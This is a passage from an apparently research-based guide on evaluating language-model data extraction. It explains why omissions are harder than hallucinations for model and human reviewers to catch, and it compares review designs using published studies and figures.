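Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a task with a complete answer. Chen and colleagues did so with their spelling and number rules, partly because they had also tested synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that lacks some synonyms. They therefore treat precision on the synonym test as a minimum. Real documents seldom offer a complete answer, and the same pattern of scores can have several causes.

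| Pattern of scores | Possible causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Precision well above recall | Scattered omissions, or a few empty or cut-off outputs | Count the missing items in each document |
| Recall well above precision | Hallucinations, real material that nobody asked for, or gaps in the reference standard | Look up a sample of the "false" items in the source |
| Both low and nearly equal | Wrong values, differences in wording, or omissions and over-inclusions that cancel out | Rescore more leniently, then compare the remaining mismatches side by side |
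| Average by document and pooled score point in opposite directions | Omissions in long lists and over-inclusions in short ones | Score short and long lists separately |
| Both high | A good extraction, or a reference standard that lacks the same items as the output | Have someone list every item in a few documents without seeing any suggestions |

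## Why missing items escape review

The most reliable way to find omissions is for someone to list every item in a document without seeing the model's output, but that means doing the extraction twice. Most reviewers instead start from the output, check each entry against the source, and correct or delete the wrong ones.

Checking each listed item against the report exposes false items, such as the seizures in the running example, but nothing on the list prompts the reviewer to look for fainting, which the model omitted. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to find fainting in the report, which is the task the model failed at.

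### Why nobody can certify a list by checking its entries

Chen and colleagues give a short proof of this. They assume an ideal reviewer who can ask whether any candidate item belongs on the list and always gets the correct answer. The reviewer doesn't know how many true items there are and has no other proof that the list covers them all. This reviewer can't certify that the list is complete unless they can ask about every candidate that is not on it.

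Suppose a medical dictionary has 1,000 terms for adverse events, and a model lists 34 of them as appearing in a trial report. A reviewer can find every false item by checking those 34 terms against the report. But even after checking 965 of the other 966 terms, the reviewer can't rule out an omission, because the results would be the same whether or not the last term was in the report.

Knowing the number of true items helps only partly. If the trial report states that 40 kinds of event occurred, a list of 34 must be incomplete, but the reviewer still has to find the missing events. The difference of six also understates the omissions, because one of the 34 entries is false and seven events are missing.

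When the source is a single document, such as a 20-page report, a reviewer can look for missing events by comparing every sentence with the extracted list. But this takes about as long as extracting the events by hand, and a tired reader can still skip a sentence.

The proof concerns whether a reviewer can be certain that nothing is missing, not how often reviewers find omissions in practice. Chen and colleagues note that a reviewer who can't certify that nothing is missing may still notice that something is. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug often causes headaches will wonder why headache isn't on the list. The proof also applies to both people and models, so it can't explain a difference between them. There may be such a difference, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

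### Review that only deletes

Suppose a reviewer may remove items but not add any, and correctly deletes *d* false ones. Precision becomes TP / (TP + FP − *d*), while recall doesn't change because it doesn't depend on false items. In the running example, deleting the false item "seizures" raises precision from 97.1% to 100%, recall stays at 82.5%, and F1 rises slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90. Every remaining error is an omission, so further rounds of this kind of review can't improve the list.

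This best case assumes the reviewer never deletes a true item. If they also deleted two real events because the trial report described them vaguely, precision would still be 100%, but recall would fall to 31/40, or 77.5%.

### Models as reviewers of short lists

Chen and colleagues tested how well models review lists by giving them answer keys, each listing the words that can express a certain meaning, and asking them to name any words that should be removed or added. They took 240 keys from WordNet and showed the models three versions of each: the correct key, one with two wrong words added, and one with two right words missing.

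| Reviewer | Planted false words caught | Planted omissions found | Removals per correct key | Additions per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The 7B and 14B models caught false words about six to seven times as often as they found omissions. They were willing to add words, since they added about one to the average correct key, but they rarely added the ones that were missing. The 72B model found more omissions, but it also added more than five words to the average correct key. The keys have only three to eight words, so someone would have to check more additions than many keys have entries. (Some of the additions may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks.)

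The removals matter just as much for delete-only review. The 7B model removed about two correct words from the average error-free key, so even if it could only delete, it would make a complete list incomplete.

Chen and colleagues then tested a stronger reviewer, GPT-5.1, on the same synonym task and on an easier one that used the spelling rules from their listing experiments. In the spelling task, the reviewer saw the rule and all 15 candidate words, so it could find any omission by checking each word. The completeness proof therefore doesn't apply to that task.

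GPT-5.1 also edited most correct keys, so a high catch rate partly results from frequent editing. The table therefore shows the catch rate minus the share of correct keys that received the same kind of edit.

| Task | Planted error | Caught | Correct keys with the same kind of edit | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling rules | False word | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 (21.5 to 39.5) |
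| Spelling rules | Omission | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 (−1.3 to 19.7) |
| Synonyms | False word | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 (13.3 to 27.3) |
| Synonyms | Omission | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 (−33.7 to −20.8) |

In both tasks, GPT-5.1's detection rate for false words is clearly above its false-alarm rate. Its detection rate for omissions cannot be distinguished from its false-alarm rate in the spelling task and is well below it in the synonym task.

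Subtracting the false-alarm rate probably makes GPT-5.1 look worse at finding omissions than it is. To get credit, it has to name a word that the researchers removed, but any word it adds to a correct key counts as a false alarm. A reviewer that adds words at random would rarely pick the right synonym, so its false-alarm rate overstates how often it would succeed by luck. Without the subtraction, the gap is smaller, but GPT-5.1 still catches false words about one and a half times as often as omissions in both tasks.

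Chen and colleagues did not test other kinds of help that might narrow the gap, such as telling the reviewer the correct number of words, providing a checklist of categories, or adding a second reviewer from another model family. The ratio of six or seven to one therefore describes only smaller models working alone on synonyms.

To test whether a model can repair its own lists, each model wrote ten lists for the same task, pooled them, and then judged every word in the pool. The pooled lists contained only 43% to 55% of the right words, so even perfect judging would have missed about half of them. The judging was also poor, and for three of the four models the final list had a lower F1 than a single attempt.

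### A record from real use

Chen and colleagues first came across the problem in a system they ran for producing school test questions, which had 43,227 scored items written by ten language models. The answer key for a fill-in-the-blank question must list every acceptable answer. An automatic evaluator found 316 omissions and 33 over-inclusions in these keys, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1.

The system had already put each key through an adversarial review, in which a model looked for faults in the draft. Over successive rounds, over-inclusions fell and omissions rose. Deleting only false answers would have left the number of omissions unchanged, so the rise suggests that the review also removed some correct ones. The 10-to-1 ratio describes the keys after review, so the original drafts may have been more balanced.

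The ratio is also weak evidence because the evaluator that classified the errors was unreliable. When it graded failed fill-in questions again, it gave the same verdict only 25% of the time. Nobody has independently checked its classifications, and Chen and colleagues treat the ratio as a sign of direction rather than a measured rate.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find omissions when given the complete original. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave models both versions, and asked for the missing lines. A simple file-comparison program could do this perfectly.

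The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also with reasoning, came second with 69.6%. For the two models that Fu and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% and added about 8,000 tokens per answer, which is longer than the two versions of the document combined.

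Fu and colleagues also tried inserting lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. Three models found nearly all the insertions in poems, with an F1 of about 99.5%. On deleted lines, the same models scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2%. This comparison exaggerates how much easier insertions are to find in data extraction, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem even without the original, whereas a false entry such as "seizures" looks normal in a list of adverse events.

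In another test, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. They suggest that models miss deletions because attention, the mechanism that relates each part of a text to the other parts, can pick out an inserted line but has nothing to pick out where a line was deleted.

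That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out others. The marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would make the task easier for any reader. Markers aren't a practical remedy either, because a person who could place one correctly would already have found the omission.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that a long run of deleted lines is easier to reproduce than scattered single ones. If the same is true of extraction, a list that lacks only one or two items may be especially hard to check.

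These scores are old. AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, ranks 14 models, with the same Gemini model at the top. GPT-5.1's results on answer keys are a better guide to recent models, although the task is different, and so are the results of a much larger test on clinical notes.

### Clinical notes with one missing fact

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes to test LLM judges, which are language models that check another model's output. Each pair has a clean note and a copy with one error. The judge receives the consultation transcript and one note, and must decide whether the note is sound.

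The evaluation used 495 pairs from 112 consultations. In 293 pairs, the flawed note is missing a fact. In the other 202, it has an added or altered fact, which corresponds to a hallucination or a wrong value in extraction.

Removing a fact completely was hard because clinical notes are repetitive. Of 126 attempts, only 71 passed a check by models from different families. In most of the rest, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore also includes notes where a fragment or a restatement of the fact remains.

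Fox and colleagues compared eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices. The judge either checks only whether the note is faithful to the transcript or also checks whether it is complete. It gives either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answers either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

The table shows two measures. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below its clean copy, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. Detection is the share of notes with an omission that the judge flags when it sees each note alone. Detection means little without the share of clean notes that the same judge flags.

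| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
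| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge design was good at recognising added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) and poor at recognising omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The faithfulness-only judges weren't asked to look for omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising. However, asking about completeness helped little. The two yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also almost a third of the clean ones.

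### Better prompts and more reasoning

The company where Fox and colleagues work uses a judge whose prompt states that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement did not improve detection, which went from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1% with all three prompts. Even with that instruction, the judge missed about three-quarters of the notes with omissions.

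Fox and colleagues also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination for the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower for new notes.

All of these judges answered without reasoning. On a subset of 151 pairs, high reasoning raised a plain judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, but made almost no difference to a judge whose prompt had eight worked examples. Results on added and altered content also improved, so reasoning did not close the gap between those errors and omissions.

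### Listing the facts before checking the note

A question such as "Is anything missing?" gives the judge no particular fact to look for. Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing it with many specific questions, in four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance.
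3. A judge checks whether each remaining fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

For example, if the transcript mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the judge now only has to look for the allergy in the note, rather than notice that it is missing.

The other method does all this in one prompt, which came from an earlier run of the rewriting program. Following the prompt, the model lists the transcript's facts, checks each one and then scores the note. The method works only if the model can reason at length before answering. Fox and colleagues ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if it scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two runs.

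| Method | Omissions detected | Critical omissions detected | False alarms | Cost per note | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate steps | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its importance |
| One prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

The single prompt finds more omissions, but a reviewer who receives only a score has to search the whole transcript to find what is missing. The four-step method narrows the search to one named fact. The single prompt's cost advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because $0.046 appears to be the price of one run rather than three.

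On the subset of 151 pairs, the plain judge without reasoning scored 0.570. Giving it a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634, and asking for a verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. So the list accounts for about 30% of the gain, and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

Omissions are hard to detect from an overall score because one missing fact hardly changes it. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. When the system flagged notes whose coverage fell below a cut-off, it detected 7.6% of the omissions in the subset at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. When it used the same verdicts to flag any note missing a critical fact, it detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

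### How far to trust the improvement

The four-step method closely resembles how Fox and colleagues built their test, because they also listed the facts in a transcript before removing one from a note. The same model made both lists, so it may have been especially likely to list the facts that were later missing. In response, they point to a simpler fact-checking method that used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, and did about as well on paired discrimination. They also had a physician examine ten notes on which the four-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician agreed with the four-step method every time, but was one of the paper's authors.

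The benefit also depends on the model. Most of the tests used a single judge model from the GPT family. When Fox and colleagues switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro, an ordinary judge that gave one score for faithfulness and completeness detected 19.9% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. When every note scoring below a perfect 10 was flagged, it detected 44.9%, more than either listing method did with the GPT judge, but false alarms rose to 9.6%, which was also higher than for those methods. On the 151-pair subset, with Gemini and 2.1% false alarms for both approaches, the four-step method detected 22.1% of omissions and the ordinary judge 16.5%, a difference of only 5.6 percentage points. The ordinary Gemini judge still did worse on omissions than on added or altered content, with a paired discrimination of 0.683 compared with 0.961.

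Omissions were even harder to detect in real notes. Fox and colleagues ran the methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 with no confirmed error. The four-step method flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the original review missed, but users can't assume that the false-alarm rates from the artificial notes will hold for real ones. With a stricter cut-off chosen for the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. The best ordinary GPT judge, at its original cut-off, flagged 29.9% and 9.8%.

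Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which develops commercial evaluation tools, and they designed the four-step method themselves. They have released the prompts, the test pairs and the judges' answers, so others can check the main results.

### From clinical notes to extraction tables

Clinical notes are summaries, so checking whether they include facts from the transcript, as the benchmark does, is a stricter test than asking whether a clinician would want those facts included. No outside clinicians have confirmed that the removed facts count as omissions. This is less of a problem in extraction, because a request for every adverse event already specifies what to include.

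Tables also avoid a problem that both listing methods almost always missed, where a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the four-step method flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. A table of adverse events either has a row for fainting or doesn't, and a program can compare two lists of events far more easily than a model can search a note.

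But the four-step method begins by listing the facts in the source, which for an open list is the extraction task itself. For the trial report, a model would have to extract the adverse events again without seeing the first list, and the two lists would then be compared. If only the second list includes fainting, the reviewer has a specific event to look up. If both lists omit it, the comparison won't reveal the omission, and models often miss the same items, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did in the knee-surgery studies.

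A second list also doesn't replace checking the entries on the first. The four-step method's coverage score was much worse than an ordinary judge at detecting added or altered content (0.661 against 0.939), because an invented entry leaves the real facts in place. Someone, or another model, still has to search the trial report to find seizures.

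## What human checkers catch and miss

Most of the model reviewers in the previous section were far better at spotting false content than missing content. People may not share this weakness. The main evidence is a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, in which physicians overlooked missing advice and wrong facts about equally often.

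### Errors in draft replies to patients

Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". The physicians worked at 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes each one:

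- a drug name had a typo;
- advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date;
- the reply to a patient with urgent signs of a possible blood clot did not recognise them;
- the reply about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated the illness as a stomach bug.

The drug name and the vaccination advice are factual errors, while the other two replies lacked a warning that the patient might need urgent care. According to a digest by epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and one physician caught all four. Fox and colleagues take the similar miss rates as a sign that omissions are particularly hard for machine reviewers, not for reviewers in general, though they call the comparison "indicative only".

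The published summaries allow a rough estimate of how often the physicians caught each kind of error. Five physicians noticed the ketoacidosis, so 15 missed it. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, or about 53 misses in 80 chances across the group, so about 13 physicians must have missed each of the other three errors. By these figures, the physicians caught about 12 of 40 omissions (30%) and 14 of 40 factual errors (35%).

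That is a small gap, but the study is too small to rule out a large one. Even if all 80 decisions were independent, the true difference could be anything from about 25 points in favour of factual errors to 15 points the other way. The study also used only two messages of each kind, so one unusually subtle typo could hide a real difference.

The result also doesn't carry over easily to extraction from long documents. A physician knows the signs of ketoacidosis before opening the patient's message and can disagree with what the reply says about stomach viruses. In the running example, by contrast, the list of adverse events looks normal without fainting, and a reviewer can't tell from medical knowledge whether anyone in the trial fainted. The patient's message is also much shorter than a 20-page trial report.

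The low catch rate for plainly visible errors does carry over. About two-thirds of the physicians let a wrong fact through, and 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts.

### Omissions next to their source

Radiologists also did about equally well on omissions and insertions in a test reported in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Twelve radiologists each checked 100 emergency reports in Chinese, half of which contained planted errors. A radiology report has a "findings" section, which describes the scan, and an "impression", which sums up the diagnosis. In a typical omission, the findings describe thickened sinuses with fluid in them, but the impression reads "normal study". In a typical insertion, the findings describe a displaced fracture, but the impression calls it nondisplaced.

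The table adds up the individual radiologists' results. Residents are still in training, and attendings rank between them and the senior radiologists.

| Radiologists | Omissions caught | Insertions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seniors | 36 of 48 (75%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| 4 attendings | 32 of 48 (67%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| 4 residents | 21 of 48 (44%) | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| All 12 | 89 of 144 (62%) | 60 of 96 (63%) |

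Experience made more difference than the type of error. The radiologists raised false alarms on only 2% to 8% of the reports, so they weren't finding omissions by marking everything. Some of the model reviewers, by contrast, flagged omissions in complete lists almost as often as in incomplete ones. The radiologists' totals rest on only 12 different omissions and 8 different insertions, and the 12 radiologists worked in two groups of six under different conditions.

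These omissions are much easier to find than a missing adverse event, because the source is a short paragraph directly above the summary and the two often contradict each other. The radiologists took about two to three minutes per report, enough time to compare every finding with the summary. So people can detect omissions well when a full comparison is short and they make it, but this may not apply to a 20-page trial report, where a full comparison takes much longer.

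### Clinicians asked to look for omissions

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers a longer source. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of consultations or hospital stays. They read both the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, and then edited it. About half of the reviews included flags from CARE, a tool that marks likely omissions and hallucinations. The other 38 had no flags.

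Without flags, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. GPT-5 had labeled both kinds of error. The two rates again look similar at first sight.

Both percentages are imperfect measures of detection. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of these were labeled as omissions. They took 11.4 minutes per review and 8.4 seconds per source sentence, which implies that the average source had about 80 sentences. Someone who highlighted 33 of 80 sentences at random would find roughly 40% of the omissions, so 50.4% is not far above chance. This estimate is rough because the sources varied greatly in length. The radiologists' results are more convincing because their false-alarm rates were low.

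The 47% for hallucinations has a similar problem, because a clinician can rewrite a false sentence without noticing that it is false. One of the three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, reported rewriting most summaries from scratch. Their results also differed widely, with the three finding 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions in the reviews without flags.

Some of the "missed" omissions may be differences of opinion about what a summary needs. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of software that suggests possible omissions, two clinicians independently judged the same ten suggestions for each of 25 hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, but both agreed on only 2.84. Checkers have less reason to disagree about what to include when the request is for every adverse event, so a low catch rate there would be harder to attribute to differences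 of opinion.

### Whether anyone thinks to look

Bedi and colleagues told their clinicians to look for missing content. Reviewers may not do so on their own. Roberts and colleagues describe an ongoing interview study in which all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised hallucination as a concern about clinical AI. None had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer brought them up, but all eight then agreed that omissions were a significant concern.

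Eight interviews is a very small sample, and they show what clinicians worry about, not what they notice when they check a document. People may also name hallucination first just because the word is more familiar. Still, a reviewer who has never considered omissions has little reason to check the source for them.

The usual safeguard, a link from each statement to its source, doesn't prompt checkers to look for omissions, because a missing fact has no link. Roberts and colleagues know of no equivalent safeguard for omissions except reading the full record, which uses up the time the tool was meant to save.

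They also acknowledge that users often don't follow the links, so a hallucination that a link makes easy to catch may still go unnoticed.

Reviewers who already know the source behave differently from those who don't. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers. Ten scientists who had not helped develop the study's error checklist noticed incomplete answers without it. The checklist seemed to help them most with subtle hallucinations and citation errors, which they had been overlooking.

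In an earlier example from the same project, one question was about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into use. The expert called the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array. Someone who had never read the paper would have had no reason to suspect another test existed.

So omissions aren't inherently harder for people to notice. An author can compare the answer with what they already know should be in it, and so can a physician who recognises ketoacidosis. A reviewer who receives a table of adverse events from an unfamiliar trial would have to read the report and list the events to see whether any are missing.

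### Misled by a machine's silence

A reviewer with no list of their own may treat the model's list as complete. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, distinguish between failing to act because the machine gave no prompt and following a prompt that is wrong. In extraction, overlooking fainting would be the first kind of error, and accepting the invented seizures would be the second.

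Skitka and colleagues studied a simulated flight task, not document review. They concluded that automated cues seem to make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information", a finding that *Black Box Warning* quotes in an argument about medical AI. That behaviour would let an omission through, since the only evidence of the omitted fainting is in the report.

Mammography is a closer parallel. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi et al., 2004) studied readers whose software marked suspicious areas but failed to mark some cancers. These readers were less likely to detect the unmarked cancers than readers who had no software. The lack of a mark seems to have reassured them.

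A wrong suggestion can mislead people just as badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked. They also saw a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

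| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of them had the mammogram in front of them and could have corrected the rating. *Black Box Warning* mentions a similar problem in real practice, where clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A reviewer who trusts the model may therefore well accept a hallucination in a table, even though it is easy to check.

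These are analogies, and wrong entries in a table may be easier to reject than wrong ratings of a mammogram. This is because a reviewer can check whether a report mentions seizures by searching for the word, whereas rating a mammogram takes expert judgment.

The study by Bedi and colleagues is a more direct, though very small, test of whether missing flags mislead reviewers. In the 37 reviews with flags, CARE marked 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% by themselves. They therefore found about half of the 43.3% that CARE left unmarked, almost the same as the 50.4% they found with no tool. If the missing flags had reassured them, this share should have dropped.

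The clinicians had explicit instructions to look for omissions, which may have protected them. There were only three of them, and the omissions CARE left unmarked may have been easier or harder for people to find than the rest. But the result is a reason not to assume reviewers of text will behave like Alberdi and colleagues' mammogram readers.

### When errors are rare

Wolfe and colleagues found that people are more likely to miss a target when it seldom appears (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). Tests with planted errors may therefore overestimate how many errors a reviewer will catch in ordinary work. Half of the radiology reports in Shen and colleagues' main test contained an error. When they ran the model DeepSeek-R1 on 800 real reports that nobody had yet reviewed, it found 117 confirmed errors, about one for every seven reports. Omissions were the most common type,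 with 56. Biro and colleagues put errors in four of 18 drafts and suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine.

The same effect could occur in extraction, but mainly for false entries. If a table has 99% precision, only about one in every hundred entries a reviewer checks will be false, and the reviewer could become careless between them. Omissions may be far more common in the same table, but checking its entries wouldn't reveal them. Better models could therefore make people worse at catching hallucinations too, although nobody seems to have tested this with extraction tables, and searching an image is a different task from comparing a number with a page.

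### People checking extracted items

The labelling of the DocRED dataset is the closest match to a human check of a machine-made list, because annotators corrected a list of suggested relations. In the passages that Huang and colleagues relabelled, the annotators had added only about 2% of the relations missing from the suggestions.

The annotators could see the full passage, and their instructions mentioned missing items. Those two advantages were enough for the radiologists to find most omissions, but a radiologist has only a few findings to compare with the impression, whereas a DocRED passage has almost 400 possible pairs. Most extraction tasks require a number of comparisons between those two, so their catch rates probably fall in between as well.

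The DocRED dataset shows that telling annotators to add missing items can have almost no effect. It can't show that the annotators were worse at finding omissions than at finding false entries, because there is no matching figure for how many false suggestions they deleted.

The best evidence on data extraction from medical trials is Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison of human-verified Claude extractions with human-only ones. Based on their recall and precision scores, for every 1,000 true items, the verified Claude extractions would have about 106 false negatives and the human-only extractions about 135. Each would have about nine false positives.

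This pattern would appear if checkers remove false entries and overlook missing ones, but it would also appear if the first draft had very few false entries. The scores describe the tables after verification, so they can't show how much of the precision came from the checker. Some of the false negatives may also be wrong values rather than missing ones, because studies in this field don't always count a wrong value as both a false positive and a false negative.

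The scores do show that a table can still lack a substantial share of its items after a person has checked it. People working without AI made more errors of recall than people checking Claude, so misplaced trust in a machine can't explain all of the 106. Omissions are a familiar problem in human extraction, along with typing mistakes and misread data. This is one reason Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous systematic reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently.

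The larger trial planned for Claude Sonnet 4.6 will repeat the comparison with two teams, one of which won't use AI. A senior researcher who doesn't know which team produced which answer will settle any differences.

This design can also miss omissions. According to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, the senior researcher will consult the trial report only where the two teams disagree. If both teams leave a field blank, that will count as agreement even if the report contains the answer. The trial should give a fair idea of which team omits more, but not of how much they both leave out.

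## Designing the human check for the dominant error

Suppose every entry in the running example links to the sentence it came from, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to follow a link and compare the two. Checking all 34 entries takes 17 minutes and removes the one false entry, seizures. That brings precision to 100% but leaves recall at 82.5%.

To find the seven omissions, the reviewer has to read the 20-page report. At three minutes a page, that takes an hour. (Both speeds are assumptions, and a dense safety table could easily take longer.)

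Searching for omissions takes less time per error found, even though it takes an hour in total. Finding seven omissions in 60 minutes works out to one every 8.6 minutes, compared with 17 minutes for the single false entry. A reader who misses three of the seven still spends 15 minutes on each one found.

Which check takes longer depends on the document, because the time to check entries depends on the length of the list and the time to look for omissions depends on the length of the source. At the same speeds, checking the 13 fields for a credit agreement in Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark takes 6.5 minutes, while reading an average agreement of 137 pages takes almost seven hours. For a research paper's citations, checking the entries can take longer. A hundred extracted citations take 50 minutes to check one by one, but the reference list may fill only four pages, which take 12 minutes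 to read.

### What each check can find

Source links make the 17-minute check possible. Without them, a reviewer who needs two minutes to find each entry in the report would spend 68 minutes on the list, longer than it would take to read the whole report.

Li and colleagues had their models name the section of the paper that each value came from, but this couldn't help with missing fields, which made up most of the errors. Links from values to their source sentences can still help with omissions indirectly if software highlights every linked sentence in the report. A reviewer can then see that page 14, for example, supplied no entries, and read that page first.

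Full re-reading works best if the reviewer goes through the report and ticks off each event on the list as it comes up. An event missing from the list is an omission, and an entry still unticked at the end is probably false. One reading therefore checks for both kinds of error, so the separate 17-minute check is unnecessary.

The drawback is that reading uses up the time the model saved. Vivekanantha and colleagues cite a median saving of 41 minutes per study when people checked Claude's extractions instead of doing all the work themselves, so an hour's reading would take longer than the time saved.

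In **independent second extraction**, a second person makes their own list before seeing the first. This addresses another weakness of re-reading, since a reader with the list in hand may start to trust it. Reading takes an hour, writing 40 entries at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes, and looking up the eight differences between the lists takes four minutes, or 84 minutes in total.

Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently and considers this highly desirable for all other data, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*. Teams with less time may have one person extract and another verify, or have two people extract a sample of studies independently until they agree closely, and then stop duplicating the work.

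How much a second extractor helps depends on how often the first makes errors. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, a trial protocol, cites an error rate of about 30% for a single human extractor, regardless of experience. That figure counts "any small discrepancy" from the reference standard, so the rate of serious errors is presumably much lower. In the protocol's own pilot data, however, less experienced extractors made more errors.

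The second extractor can also be a model, which is much cheaper. Suppose it extracts 31 events from the trial report, of which 30 are right and 27 of those are also on the first list. The two lists then differ on 11 entries. Six real events and one false one (seizures) are only on the first list, while three real events and one false one are only on the second. Looking up those 11 entries takes five and a half minutes, removes both false ones and recovers the three omissions, which raises recall to 36/40, or 90%.

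The comparison misses the four events that are on neither list. The two models in Vivekanantha and colleagues' study also left out some of the same information. They extracted all eight surgical studies for a total of $3.22 and gave equivalent answers in 342 of the 384 fields. A reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have had 42 fields to check, but would have missed about 27 others where both models gave the same incomplete answer.

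**Targeted reading** means reading only the pages where omissions seem likely. Suppose four of the seven omissions are in the five pages that contain the safety tables and the text around them. Reading those pages takes 15 minutes, or just under four minutes per omission. Reading the other 15 pages takes 45 minutes and finds the remaining three, at 15 minutes per omission.

The pages with the most events may not have the most omissions. If models find more in terse text than in narrative, as they did in the tests on clinical decisions, a reviewer who reads only the safety tables will also miss the events that the model missed in the narrative, such as fainting.

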